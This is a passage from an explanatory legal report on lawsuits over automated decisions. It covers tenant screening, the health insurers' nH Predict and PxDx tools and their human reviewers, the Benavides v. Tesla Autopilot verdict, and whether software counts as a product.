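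The best way to test that defense is to check whether the people a tool scores go on to pay as their scores predicted. If voucher holders with low scores pay their rent as reliably as tenants with high scores, credit history is a poor reason to reject them. Landlords rarely know whether they do, because they have no payment records for the people they turned away. Tenants such as Douglas, whom a landlord first rejected and then accepted, could provide a small but useful comparison. Neither the SafeRent nor the Earnest settlement required the company to prove that its scores predicted what they were supposed to.

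### The federal retreat since April 2025

In January 2023 the federal government supported the plaintiffs against SafeRent. *Justice Department Files Statement of Interest in Fair Housing Act Case* quotes the housing department's top lawyer as saying that screening policies must not have an unjustified disparate impact, whether or not they use an algorithm.

President Trump reversed this approach in an April 2025 executive order that told all federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. He argued that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued over statistical disparities. That risk is real, and the Supreme Court warned in 2015 that careless use of disparate impact could lead to quotas. But an employer with a good reason for its test can defend it without any quota, and a less discriminatory test can ignore race completely.

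Several agencies followed the order:

- In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.
- In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on lending discrimination.
- In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.
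- In January 2026, the housing department proposed deleting its own disparate impact rules.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs keep most of their claims. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal job discrimination law in 1991, and the Supreme Court has recognized such claims under the Fair Housing Act and for age discrimination against employees. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims over age, although the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* has allowed one to proceed. Lending claims are less secure because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the federal lending law covers disparate impact. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce the disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

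The loss of federal investigations may do more damage than the changes to the rules. Rejected job applicants must still file a discrimination complaint with the commission before they sue, but if it closes the file, they go to court without any evidence it might have gathered. They then have to pay for their own experts, which they can often afford only in a class action, and a judge has refused to let mortgage applicants sue Wells Fargo as a class. The order does not stop federal agencies from pursuing disparate treatment, so the commission could still bring a case like the one against iTutorGroup.

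Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools, and New York wrote the doctrine into its human rights law the same month. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect or from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest less than three months after Trump's order.

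## What do the health insurance cases show about human review?

When people challenge an automated decision, the company or agency often replies that a person made the final decision. A Canadian court accepted that reply in the visa case involving Chinook. In three proposed US class actions, patients allege that health insurers promised them individual decisions by clinicians and then let software decide. No court has yet determined whether that happened, but one judge has rejected the argument that a doctor's click is enough to fulfill such a promise.

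### Estimating a stay and matching a bill

The patients suing UnitedHealth and Humana had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people. They needed care after serious illness or injury, often following a hospital stay. The insurer decides before or during such care whether to pay for it, so a denial can arrive while the patient is still recovering and must then go without the care or pay for it themselves.

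Both lawsuits concern nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that also worked for Humana. The tool compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients, and estimates how much care the patient will need. The plaintiffs allege that the insurers treated this estimate as a limit on care, regardless of what the patient's doctor recommended, and threatened to fire employees who departed from it. In *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients suing Humana allege that it used the tool "in place of real doctors".

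Even a good estimate of how long patients will need care is a bad limit on how long an insurer pays for it. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 14, 17, 24 and 35 days of care. The average is 20 days, so an estimate of 20 is accurate for the group and useful for planning when patients might go home. But if the insurer stops paying on day 20, one patient loses 4 days of necessary care and another loses 15.

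Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", runs a simpler check, comparing the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagging claims that don't meet preset criteria. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors then rejected these claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. They say the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which works out to about 100 hours in total.

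A tool like this can go wrong when the codes leave out something important. Cigna's coverage policy accepts a certain ultrasound scan for women at increased risk of ovarian cancer. If the bill listed only a routine checkup as the reason for the scan, a code comparison could reject the claim even though the doctor's notes recorded a strong family history of the disease. A reviewer would have to open the file to see that history.

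### The insurers' account

UnitedHealth says clinicians make the decisions. In 2023 a spokesperson said that nH Predict was "not used to make coverage determinations" and served as a guide to the help a patient might need (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). At a hearing in August 2024, the company's lawyer told the judge that UnitedHealth strongly denied using AI in place of clinicians' individual decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Motions Hearing*, 2024). McKnight's reported that Humana called the claims against it false.

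Cigna argued that PxDx lets its medical directors, who are doctors, review claims and approve or deny them. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters little here, because a fixed list of acceptable pairs can decide a claim as completely as a trained model can.

The tools have reasonable uses. A nursing home that charges by the day has a reason to keep patients longer than necessary, and an estimate based on similar patients can prompt an insurer to ask why someone is still there. Many mismatched codes probably reflect treatments that a plan doesn't cover, and a doctor would add little by studying each one. The disagreement is over what happened after the software produced its estimate or flagged a claim.

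### Why the plan documents became central

The Medicare cases almost failed before reaching that question. Federal law requires patients to finish a four-level appeals process before suing over Medicare benefits, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. They alleged that the insurers made finishing impossible by issuing a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and by paying the few claims that reached the later stages so that no final decision ever came. Both courts excused the plaintiffs from the requirement, assuming for now that these allegations were true.

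The insurers also argued preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting or overlapping state law. Congress made Medicare's standards override almost all state law on Medicare Advantage plans, and those standards cover which services an insurer must pay for and how it must decide. Judge John Tunheim therefore dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). To decide whether UnitedHealth acted in bad faith, for instance, he would have had to judge whether using nH Predict to deny care was reasonable, a question that federal standards govern.

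The contract claim survived because a court can decide it without judging whether any patient needed another week in a nursing home. UnitedHealth told customers in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care, and a court can compare that promise with what the company did. A related claim, that UnitedHealth broke the duty of good faith that every contract carries, survived for the same reason.

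| Case and ruling | Claims going ahead | Claims dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, February 2025 | Breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith | Unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and three claims under state statutes, all preempted |
| *Barrows v. Humana*, August 2025 | Breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment, fraud | Insurance bad faith and three unfair-practices claims, all preempted |
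| *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, March 2025 | Breach of fiduciary duty for three plaintiffs, California unfair competition for two of them | Wrongful denial of benefits for all six plaintiffs |

The Humana case shows how much depended on the way patients worded their claims. Both groups of patients alleged unjust enrichment, which means keeping money that one should in fairness return. The patients suing UnitedHealth based this claim on medical payments they said they were owed, so Tunheim would have had to examine what Medicare covers. The patients suing Humana said they had paid premiums for individual assessments they never got. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let their claim go ahead in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). One sentence of that ruling calls the claim preempted, but the reasoning and the final order both allow it.

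Humana's promise was also vaguer than UnitedHealth's. According to Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the plaintiffs rely on a statement that Humana would work with patients' doctors "to help [them] get the most appropriate care". An insurer could consult a patient's doctor and still let software make the decision, so this promise may be harder to enforce.

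The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that Tunheim's approach made other lawsuits possible, provided they challenge only whether an insurer's use of AI fits its contract. Tunheim later confirmed that the remaining claims cover only breaches of the plan documents, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). This is a serious limitation because UnitedHealth could lose even if nH Predict's estimates were excellent, or win with terrible ones if clinicians really made the decisions. An insurer could also protect itself by removing the promise that clinicians will make the decisions from its documents.

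Appeals courts may reject some versions of the argument. In July 2026, a federal appeals court in California rejected state-law claims over how UnitedHealth markets its Medicare Advantage plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). That decision doesn't bind the courts in Minnesota or Kentucky. The fraud claim against Humana seems the most vulnerable to similar reasoning, because it concerns what the company failed to tell people before they bought a plan.

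The contract argument also changes what the plaintiffs can recover. One measure of their losses is how much they overpaid for plans that were worth less without the promised review, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Everyone who bought a plan could claim this loss, including people whose care the insurer never denied. UnitedHealth has responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On September 1, 2026, a magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add this defense and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

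In the Humana case, the plaintiffs had until October 15, 2026 to request class certification. The *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky sets an April 2027 deadline for the last brief on that request, so the court is unlikely to rule before then.

### The button-pushing argument in the Cigna case

The Cigna plaintiffs sued in California in July 2023, after the news organization ProPublica reported on PxDx, according to Courthouse News Service. Their main claim is under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which requires those who run a health plan to follow its terms. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna pointed out that the plaintiffs had described doctors using PxDx to deny claims, and argued that this met the promise.

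Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plan in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that this reading would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and held that it conflicted with the plan's plain language. The ruling interprets what the plan promises but does not decide whether Cigna's doctors did as little as the plaintiffs allege.

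Drozd also allowed a claim under a California statute that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. Taking the allegations as true, he reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. ERISA overrides most state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, but not those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that the California statute regulates insurance, partly because it stops insurers from offering cheaper policies in exchange for review by something other than a clinician. The statute offers stronger protection than a contract promise because the insurer can't rewrite the statute.

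Half of the plaintiffs lost these two claims because they could not show that PxDx had affected them. A Cigna medical officer said under oath that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial, and that it had sent none to Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, or to two others. The three offered no contrary evidence, so Drozd concluded that Cigna had not used PxDx to review their insurance claims. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016 but said he learned what it meant only from ProPublica's article in 2023, when it was too late for some of his claims.

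All six also lost their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatments. They could have amended the complaint, but the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) shows that by May 2025 they were going ahead with the two surviving claims.

### What a 90% reversal rate can establish

In the Medicare lawsuits, plaintiffs allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals and that UnitedHealth therefore knew nH Predict was inaccurate. But the complaint against Humana alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to JD Supra. If so few people appeal, the reversal rate is much less informative about nH Predict's accuracy.

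Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, patients appeal 20 of the denials, and they win 18 of those appeals. If each appeal reached the right answer, at least 18 denials were wrong. Nobody has checked the other 9,980, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

More generally, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of their appeals, the share of all denials that were wrong, *w*, must lie in this range:

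*ra* ≤ *w* ≤ *ra* + (1 − *a*)

The width of the range is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal. A higher reversal rate moves the range up but doesn't narrow it.

| Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals won | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% | 97.9% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 95% |
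| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The second row uses real figures from KFF (2025), a health research organization. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* reported that people appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval and that insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials appealed. Even with far more appeals than the Humana plaintiffs allege, the range is too wide to be useful.

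Patients who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the results of appeals would make the remaining denials look worse than they are. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that the company relies on this.

A reversal may not prove an error either. A patient may win by sending records the insurer had never seen. If insurers pay late-stage claims to avoid a ruling, as the plaintiffs allege, some reversals are only concessions. A few persistent patients can also account for many of the wins. Sharon Merkley, a plaintiff suing Humana, alleges that she kept winning her appeals and that the company answered each win with a new denial, seven times in a month and five more after a later hospital stay. In the example above, one patient like her could account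 for 12 of the 18 reversals.

The best way to narrow the range is to take a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, and have independent clinicians review the full records. The inspector general of the US health department did this for 250 denials of advance approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reported that 13% of such denials met Medicare's coverage rules, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The figure covers many kinds of care and doesn't measure nH Predict, but the same method would work on denials that followed the tool's estimates. Comparing those denials with a sample made without the tool would help separate its effect from the insurer's general strictness.

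The insurers' records could also show whether the estimates worked as limits. Suppose nH Predict estimated 20 days for each of 1,000 patients. If coverage ended within a day of day 20 for 950 of them, the estimate almost certainly set the date, because similar patients recover at different speeds. If coverage ended between day 10 and day 40 and the dates followed the therapists' notes, the insurers' account would be much more convincing. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that a judge ordered broad discovery in March 2026, so the plaintiffs may be able to run this test on UnitedHealth's records.

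### Do reviewers correct the software's mistakes?

Experiments suggest that people often accept bad automated advice, even when they have the expertise to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. These doctors could see the images and had no employer pressing them to agree.

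Adding a person can even make decisions worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, probably because they could tell when to overrule it.

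There is also evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child welfare workers who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made their software show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

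That difference matters in the insurance cases because a doctor who never opens the file has only the software's result to go on, so training and good intentions won't help. In the nH Predict allegations, by contrast, a clinician may read the whole file, disagree with the estimate and follow it anyway to keep their job. The experiments don't measure how often either happens at these companies, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a tool's mistakes are harmless because a doctor signs the result. Robodebt had no such reviewers because it removed most human checks.

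### What would count as real review

Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes when they decide whether care is necessary. The federal Medicare agency also told insurers in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending a patient's post-hospital care. A reviewer therefore needs to see the relevant records, know enough to understand them, and be free to disagree with the software.

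How often reviewers overrule the tool doesn't by itself show how well they catch its mistakes, though an insurer might cite the figure as evidence that they do. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 recommended denials, 100 of them wrong, and each office overrules 50. Reviewers in the first office read the files and catch 45 of the wrong denials, while those in the second pick cases almost at random and catch 5. Both offices have an override rate of 5%, but only the first provides much protection. A low rate could also mean that the software is rarely wrong.

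A better test is for the insurer to mix some wrong denials into the reviewers' normal work, without warning them, and count how many they catch. Independent clinicians would have to agree beforehand that those denials were wrong. Time records are also useful, but mainly for showing that no review took place, since nobody can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds. A doctor who spends ten minutes on a file may still approve every denial.

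Real review would be expensive. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 300,000 denials alleged in the Cigna case would take 50,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 150 doctors. An insurer could reduce that cost by using software to approve straightforward claims and sending only possible denials to a doctor. The California statute allows this because it requires a clinician only for decisions to deny or modify care.

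## What do crash trials show about responsibility shared by driver and machine?

A driver using partial automation, much like a doctor reviewing an insurer's software, is supposed to catch the mistakes of a system that does most of the work. When neither the driver nor the system prevents a crash, a jury may have to divide the blame, as a federal jury in Miami did in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*. It found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a crash that killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla has appealed.

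### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S toward a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusted to the speed of the car ahead with steering that kept the Tesla in its lane. Engineers class it as a Level 2 system, which means the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes the crash. Judge Beth Bloom, who wrote it, relied mostly on undisputed facts.

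The cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. A dashboard message warned that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal, and the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the crash, with only a visual alert. McGee ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple.

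McGee admitted he had been looking down and that it was his job to react to stop signs. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The earlier the car could have sounded an alarm, the more the alarm could have helped. At 62 miles per hour a car covers about 91 feet a second. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard (at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity), the car needs about 297 feet to stop.

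| What the driver or car could detect | Distance from the crash | Time left at 62 mph | Result if the driver starts reacting then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intersection, to a driver watching the road | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds | Stops with about 700 feet to spare |
| The Tahoe, by radar (plaintiffs' claim) | 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | Stops with about 50 feet to spare |
| A vehicle, in video made from the crash data | 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | Hits it at about 55 mph |
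| A pedestrian, in the same video | 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | Crashes before braking |

An alarm at 170 feet would have come too late for McGee to stop, though automatic braking from that point might just have stopped the car. If he had been driving more slowly, at 45 miles per hour, the same alarm could have cut his speed at impact to about 18.

### Was the design defective?

A manufacturing defect is a mistake in building a product, while a design defect makes a product unsafe even when the company builds it as planned. Florida uses two tests for design defects. A design fails the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. The jury must also consider the technical knowledge available when the company made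 the product.

The plaintiffs challenged three features of the car. Their main experts were Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, and Mary Cummings, who testified about how drivers respond to automation. Tesla (2025) answered each criticism in its motion for a new trial.

The owner's manual said Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on roads like Card Sound Road. The plaintiffs argued that the software should have blocked it there, a restriction called geofencing. Tesla replied that only one car in 2019, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, had geofencing, while more than 70 models offered driver assistance.

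Autopilot monitored drivers by checking for hands on the wheel. A driver who ignored its alerts got a "strikeout", which locked the feature. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, and he often got around the lock by pulling over, shifting into park and starting again. Tesla recorded this behavior but did not significantly restrict his use. The plaintiffs wanted a camera that watched the driver's face, which Tesla said only four cars had at the time.

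The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee or braked once it detected the obstacles. Tesla said emergency braking in 2019 responded only to the rear of vehicles in the same lane, because braking for objects elsewhere would cause false alarms and could lead to other crashes. The sensors had detected the Tahoe in a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not control the car. Tesla also said its tests showed that none of the top-rated 2019 cars could have avoided the crash.

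The plaintiffs' experts made important concessions before trial. Moore agreed that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged. Cummings could not be certain that McGee would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot. But she said that changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because they would probably have suspended McGee's access to Autopilot. This is the plaintiffs' most persuasive argument about causation, because the strikeouts had already given Tesla evidence that McGee kept ignoring its alerts.

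In June 2025, Judge Bloom let the design claims against Tesla go to trial, holding that a jury could find that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

### Warned drivers and fading attention

To win a failure-to-warn claim, plaintiffs must show that the company had a duty to warn them of a danger, that its warnings were inadequate and that better ones would have prevented the harm. Stempel reports that the claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

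Tesla argued that a warned driver remains responsible. Its car displayed a reminder to hold the wheel whenever a driver turned on the steering feature, and looking away at 62 miles per hour is obviously dangerous. McGee had never read the manual, and under Florida precedent an inadequate warning cannot be the legal cause of an injury if the user did not read it. The defense is much stronger against the failure-to-warn claim than against the design claims, because a company can foresee that some people will ignore a warning and may be able to design for them.

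Psychologists have long known that people watch a machine less carefully once it has proved reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do several flight-simulator tasks while an automated system handled one of them. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had a constant level of reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. But when volunteers had nothing else to do, they caught the failures very well. Reliable automation may therefore become dangerous when a driver takes on a second task, such as looking for a phone.

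*Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) found a similar pattern on real roads. After a month, drivers using a system that controlled both speed and steering were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at first. US road safety regulators later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, though this was about five years after McGee's crash.

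This research shows that inattention was foreseeable, but it can't show that Autopilot caused McGee's. People drop phones in ordinary cars, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Tesla also pointed out that he was pressing the accelerator, so he wasn't just watching the car drive. His hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. Tesla offered this as proof that he was in control, but it also shows a weakness in the monitoring system, which could register his hands while his eyes were on the floor.

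The evidence also covered what Tesla had led drivers to believe. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. The jury heard predictions about self-driving by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. There was no evidence that McGee had heard them, though he said he had probably watched videos about the car online.

### The missing crash data

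Moments after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot" of its sensor data. Tesla needed this file to make a video showing what the system had detected. The plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023, and Tesla said it had never received the complete file.

In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had experience recovering data from damaged Teslas. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, he opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and found the data within minutes. After uploading the data to Tesla, the car had marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard for Teslas. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the file. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

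The plaintiffs alleged a cover-up and asked Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proved. Her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) found that Tesla had been negligent, but that there was not enough evidence that it had deliberately tried to hide or destroy the data. She ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and testing the data.

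An Autopilot engineer told the jury that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy of the data in the company's central database, Thadani and Siddiqui report. The recovered video helped both sides. It showed that the car had detected a pedestrian, and Tesla's lawyer used it to argue that an attentive driver had plenty of time to stop.

In its motion for a new trial, Tesla argued that the dispute over the data had turned the jury against it. Bloom had ruled that the data evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Tesla's complaint is reasonable, since mishandling a file after a crash can't make a car more dangerous before it. No one can tell how much the evidence affected the jurors.

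### How the jury reached $243 million

Under comparative fault, a jury gives each responsible party a percentage of the blame. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, but Florida law still let the jury assign him a share, and Tesla had to pay only its own share.

The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, made up of $70 million for Angulo and, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports, $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla's part was

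0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, and did not reduce them for McGee's fault. That brought the total to about $243 million. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the cap would be $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla argues that only its own $42.57 million share of the damages should count, which would lower the cap to about $128 million. It also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio, and that the compensatory damages were excessive because the jury gave Angulo $16 million more than he had requested.

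| Possible outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's award | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| One-to-one ratio | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| No punitive damages and Tesla's lower estimate of the losses | $22.8 million | None | $22.8 million |

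Bloom upheld the award, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9, 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the court to reject a duty to install features that were not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want a reversal or a lower punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

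A company can be reckless even if it contributed less to a crash than a reckless driver did. This weakens the argument in the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mostly blamed the driver. Tesla's better argument is that a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot death earlier in 2025, on what Tesla calls a "materially identical" record.

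### The trials Tesla won

Tesla won two earlier Autopilot trials, both in California in 2023. In one, Justine Hsu said Autopilot had swerved her Model S into a curb on a Los Angeles street. The jury awarded her nothing, and jurors told Reuters afterward that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself.

The second trial concerned Micah Lee, who died when his Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. Lee had drunk alcohol before driving, and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on. The jury cleared Tesla by a 9–3 vote on the fourth day of deliberations, although Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says the jury "had no trouble" reaching that verdict.

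The same article stresses that the victims in *Benavides* were not in the Tesla. They hadn't agreed to any warnings and had no control over the car, so a jury could blame McGee without holding them responsible for their own injuries. That probably helped them win, but it can't be the whole explanation, because two passengers who were seriously injured in Lee's crash lost their case.

The trials also differed in their evidence and legal questions. In *Benavides*, nobody disputed that at least part of Autopilot was on when McGee approached the intersection, and the recovered data showed what the car had detected. Lee's jury decided whether his car had a manufacturing defect, while the *Benavides* jury considered Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, which applied to every car of that kind. Three trials are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

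How far the driver pressed the accelerator may decide some future cases, because it would be much harder to blame the software for a crash in which the driver overrode it. McGee pressed the pedal no more than 20% of the way down, which left Autopilot at least partly engaged. In a more recent crash in Texas, a Tesla driver hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found he had pressed the pedal all the way and overridden Autopilot.

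### Is software a product?

The *Benavides* plaintiffs could use product liability law because they sued over a car, which is plainly a product. People harmed by software on its own may instead have to prove that its developer was careless.

In *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, June Rodgers sued over the 2017 killing of her son in New Jersey. She alleged that the killer had been released from jail days earlier because of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool the foundation had developed. The assessment uses nine factors, including age and past convictions, to estimate whether an arrested person will miss court or commit another crime. Judges consider the scores when they decide whom to release.

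A federal court dismissed the case in 2019, and an appeals court agreed in 2020. New Jersey's statute does not define "product", so the courts used a standard legal guide, which defines products as tangible goods sold commercially and other things distributed and used in a similar way. The appeals court held that the tool was not a product because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because information, guidance and recommendations are not products. Neither court decided whether the scores were accurate.

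The first reason would not help a company such as SafeRent, which sells its scores. The second could protect almost any scoring tool, but information is hard to distinguish from a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a mushroom guide was not a product, even though two readers who relied on it needed liver transplants. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to work as intended might be a product. A risk score has features of both information and a product, since a judge can weigh it like advice but cannot easily check how the formula works.

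Recent chatbot rulings make a similar distinction. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot app had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided the same month as the Florida ruling, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over ChatGPT's false statement that he had embezzled money. Its reasons included OpenAI's warnings that answers could be wrong and the fact that the journalist who received the statement had not believed it. Warnings helped OpenAI more than they helped Tesla because the user checked the output before anyone acted on it. New European Union rules, which apply to products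 sold from December 9, 2026, expressly count software as a product.

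## What evidence can plaintiffs get about a system?

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* learned what the Tesla's sensors had detected only after a hacker recovered the data from the car's computer. People who sue over a rejected job application or a benefit cut have no comparable device to examine, so they depend on what a judge orders the vendor or deployer to turn over. In two recent cases, judges ordered companies to disclose much about how they used their systems. One of those judges let a company withhold its own bias tests, and judges have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can see the model itself.

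### What each kind of record can prove

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can't prove alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the data the system had about a person | The data was wrong, incomplete or about someone else | The mistake changed the decision |
| Outputs: the score, estimate or recommendation | What the software told the deployer | The deployer's staff followed it |
| Logic: the rules, weights or code | How much each factor counted, at least in a simple formula | The rules suit their purpose |
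| Version history | Which version made the decision, and when an error began | Either version was accurate |
| Test results | What the company knew about errors or gaps between groups | The tool performs the same way on real applicants |
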